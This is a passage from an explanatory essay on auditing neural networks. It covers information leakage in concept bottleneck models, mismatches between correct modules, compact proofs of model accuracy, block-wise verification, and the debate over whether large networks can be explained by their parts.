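Here $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, the yes-or-no values leave one bit of uncertainty. An accuracy of 69 per cent implies at least 0.11 bits leaked.

Leakage can be much greater when both parts train together. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only the first two. Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance as the chance that the model ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, counting ties as half. A model that knows only whether the first two numbers are positive can score at most 0.875. This one scored 0.999, so its values for the two concepts must also have carried information about the third number.

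The obvious remedies did not fully work:

- Training the concept part first, without showing it the final task, still allowed leakage. The digit experiment used this method.
- Adding an unlabelled value for the missing concept did not keep the others clean, and the new value did not reliably represent that concept.
- Removing correlations between the concepts left enough information to predict each concept from the others' values.
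- Passing only "yes" or "no" blocks the route through probabilities, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a good deal about simple images.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage through probabilities to the fact that reducing an image to a few numbers still preserves some of its structure. An auditor can learn from a value's name what it was trained to represent, but must therefore try predicting other things from the value to find out what else it carries.

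### Does anything else affect the output?

Some designers should allow leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a list of concepts rarely contains everything a task requires, so a model without leakage will often be inaccurate. In identifying bird species from 22 concepts, a model without leakage was right 47.6 per cent of the time, while a model with another 500 unlabelled values was right 73.3 per cent of the time.

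The leaky model still used the named concepts in a similar way. For each species, its five most heavily weighted values included, on average, 4.3 of the top five from the model without leakage. Two models without leakage, trained from different random starting points, had 4.5 of their top five in common. When the leaky model was trained without a special training term, the overlap was only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that leakage can be benign. That is reasonable if a partial explanation is enough, but an auditor has to account for the whole output, and nobody has named the information that raised accuracy by 26 points.

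The output can also be wrong when every module works correctly. Suppose one module outputs a temperature in Celsius, and the next determines whether a temperature in Fahrenheit is above freezing. At 10 degrees Celsius, the first outputs "10" and the second outputs "below freezing". Both modules pass their own tests because the error is the mismatch in units between them. Loom's search instruction has a similar weakness, since it relies on each value occurring only once. An auditor therefore has to check what each module requires of its inputs, and whether the modules before it guarantee this.

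### Does a stated change have the predicted effect?

Separation may make a system easier to change without making it easier to understand. Seet and colleagues give the example of deep brain stimulation, in which doctors change a patient's behaviour by targeting a specific part of the brain. They can do this because brain functions are localised, even though nobody can fully describe what the targeted cells compute.

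Concept bottleneck models allow a more specific test, in which a user corrects a concept, for example by changing "black wings" from "no" to "yes", and sees whether the answer improves. Some leaky models hardly respond to such corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga made them respond by adding a training term that penalises wrong answers after all the concepts have been set to their true values.

The same term also worked on an otherwise ordinary network. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 units near the output and set them to the true concept values during training, but never trained the network to predict the concepts. Setting these units by hand later improved the network's answers. When nobody set them, the units matched their assigned concepts only partly, scoring about 0.81 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Training can thus teach a network to respond correctly when someone sets a unit, even if the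 unit is otherwise a poor guide to its concept, so an auditor has to test both the network's response and the unit's accuracy.

### Turning an account into a guarantee

A *compact proof* uses an account of how a network works to prove how accurate it is over all inputs, whereas tests cover only some. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention head, whose work divides into selection and copying. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next one down, then copies whatever it attends to.

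There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on all of them. A shorter proof uses the division into selection, copying and a direct path around the head to show that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The shortest proofs also rely on the detailed account of how selection works:

| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
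|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the detailed account | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Dividing the network into its parts reduced the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five points. The detailed account reduced the computation by only another factor of 16 and lowered the guarantee by 25 points. The networks were just as accurate as before, but the guarantee fell because the proof assumes the worst possible values for whatever the account leaves out. A poor account therefore cannot produce a strong guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this reason, to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity regardless of its source.

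Compounding errors are the main obstacle. If each of ten modules can add an error of 0.01 and double any error it receives, the final error can reach 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or 10.23. The real errors may mostly cancel, but a proof can use this only if someone knows why they do. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix in their single attention head separately, the guarantee became worthless, although the combined error was small.

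Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to verify a language model one block at a time. For each block, a program would calculate the range of outputs that a given range of inputs can produce. It would also calculate an upper bound on how far the block can differ from its readable replacement, such as a transcoder. The results could be joined if each block's outputs always fell within the range of inputs already checked for the next block. This check would catch an out-of-range value, but not an in-range value with the wrong meaning, such as 10 degrees Celsius read as 10 degrees Fahrenheit.

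They have not yet verified a whole model this way. At one layer of GPT-2, the range of inputs they could check was about five times too small. Special training reduced their proven limit on one replacement's error by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive small changes to the input. This was partly due to the model itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21 per cent of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym.

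Somani proved that a circuit with three connections, in a model the size of GPT-2 small, chose the right closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and that each connection was necessary for some of them. The proofs took 67 seconds. But Somani had built this circuit around a written program, and the proof does not apply to the original model. The only circuit that was always right on the similar task of choosing a closing bracket used all 144 attention heads.

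*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to search for circuits that provably agree with the network over a continuous range of inputs, but notes that current verification programs cannot handle the most advanced models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that compact proofs and provable circuits are still limited to small models.

### Are large networks too complex to explain by their parts?

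In the AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability is unlikely to succeed. They note that meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists do not explain behaviour by measuring every nerve cell. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, so they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could, the model would probably not need to be so large. A short explanation would also omit rare cases, where the dangers often lie. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many units, and point out that models often behave much the same after whole layers are removed.

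Simon's paper answers part of this. A description can be simpler than the thing it describes. One of his arrays has 64 letters, but 35 symbols are enough to describe it because it contains repeated blocks. The parts of a nearly decomposable system can also be studied one at a time, so nobody has to hold the whole system in mind at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. These replies depend on what the network has learned. A large network might have little repetition and no weakly connected parts, in which case its size would be a real barrier.

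The point about rare cases is harder to answer. Gross and colleagues' shortest proofs guarantee about 70 per cent accuracy for networks that are right 99.9 per cent of the time. For the remaining inputs, the account of the network is too coarse to show that its answer is right, though it nearly always is. This gap appeared even though the networks had only one attention head and a task simple enough to state in one sentence.

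But the objection applies to explaining everything a network does, and many audits require less. An auditor may only need to know whether the public version of a model can still use its virology module. Separation helps most with such questions, because if the module is disconnected, the auditor has no connection to explain. The essay's evidence also comes from networks not trained to be readable, so it provides little evidence about whether networks trained with separate parts would be easier to explain.

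### Who does the reading?

No one seems to have published an experiment comparing how well people audit a modular network and an ordinary one of equal ability. Researchers could plant the same faults in both networks and record how many the auditors find, how long they take and how often they report faults that do not exist. They could also ask the auditors to predict the networks' answers to new inputs. Without such an experiment, the claim that people find modular networks easier to audit rests on individual cases, such as the masks that helped designers find a fault in a network answering questions about pictures. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people were reluctant to give up accuracy for interpretability, but this concerns people's preferences rather than their ability to find mistakes.

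Small modules are still useful even though language models can already do much of the reading, because the number of combinations to check multiplies with each module that interacts with the others. A program that checks 1,000 cases a second would take about 17 minutes to check all 1,048,576 combinations of the ten modules. With 20 modules that all interact, it would take about 35 years. Even a program a million times faster could handle only about ten more modules in the same time. If the 20 modules were independent, they would need just 80 tests, four for each module.

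Simpler wiring also seems to help automated interpretation, since the rules that language models wrote for individual weights held up more often in sparse models than in dense ones. But a convincing description is weak evidence that a network has learned anything. Ladner and Althoff cite work in which automated descriptions of features scored about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones. As automated descriptions become more common, auditors will need more ways to check them that do not depend on how convincing they sound. Compact proofs are one such check, because they work the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the description.
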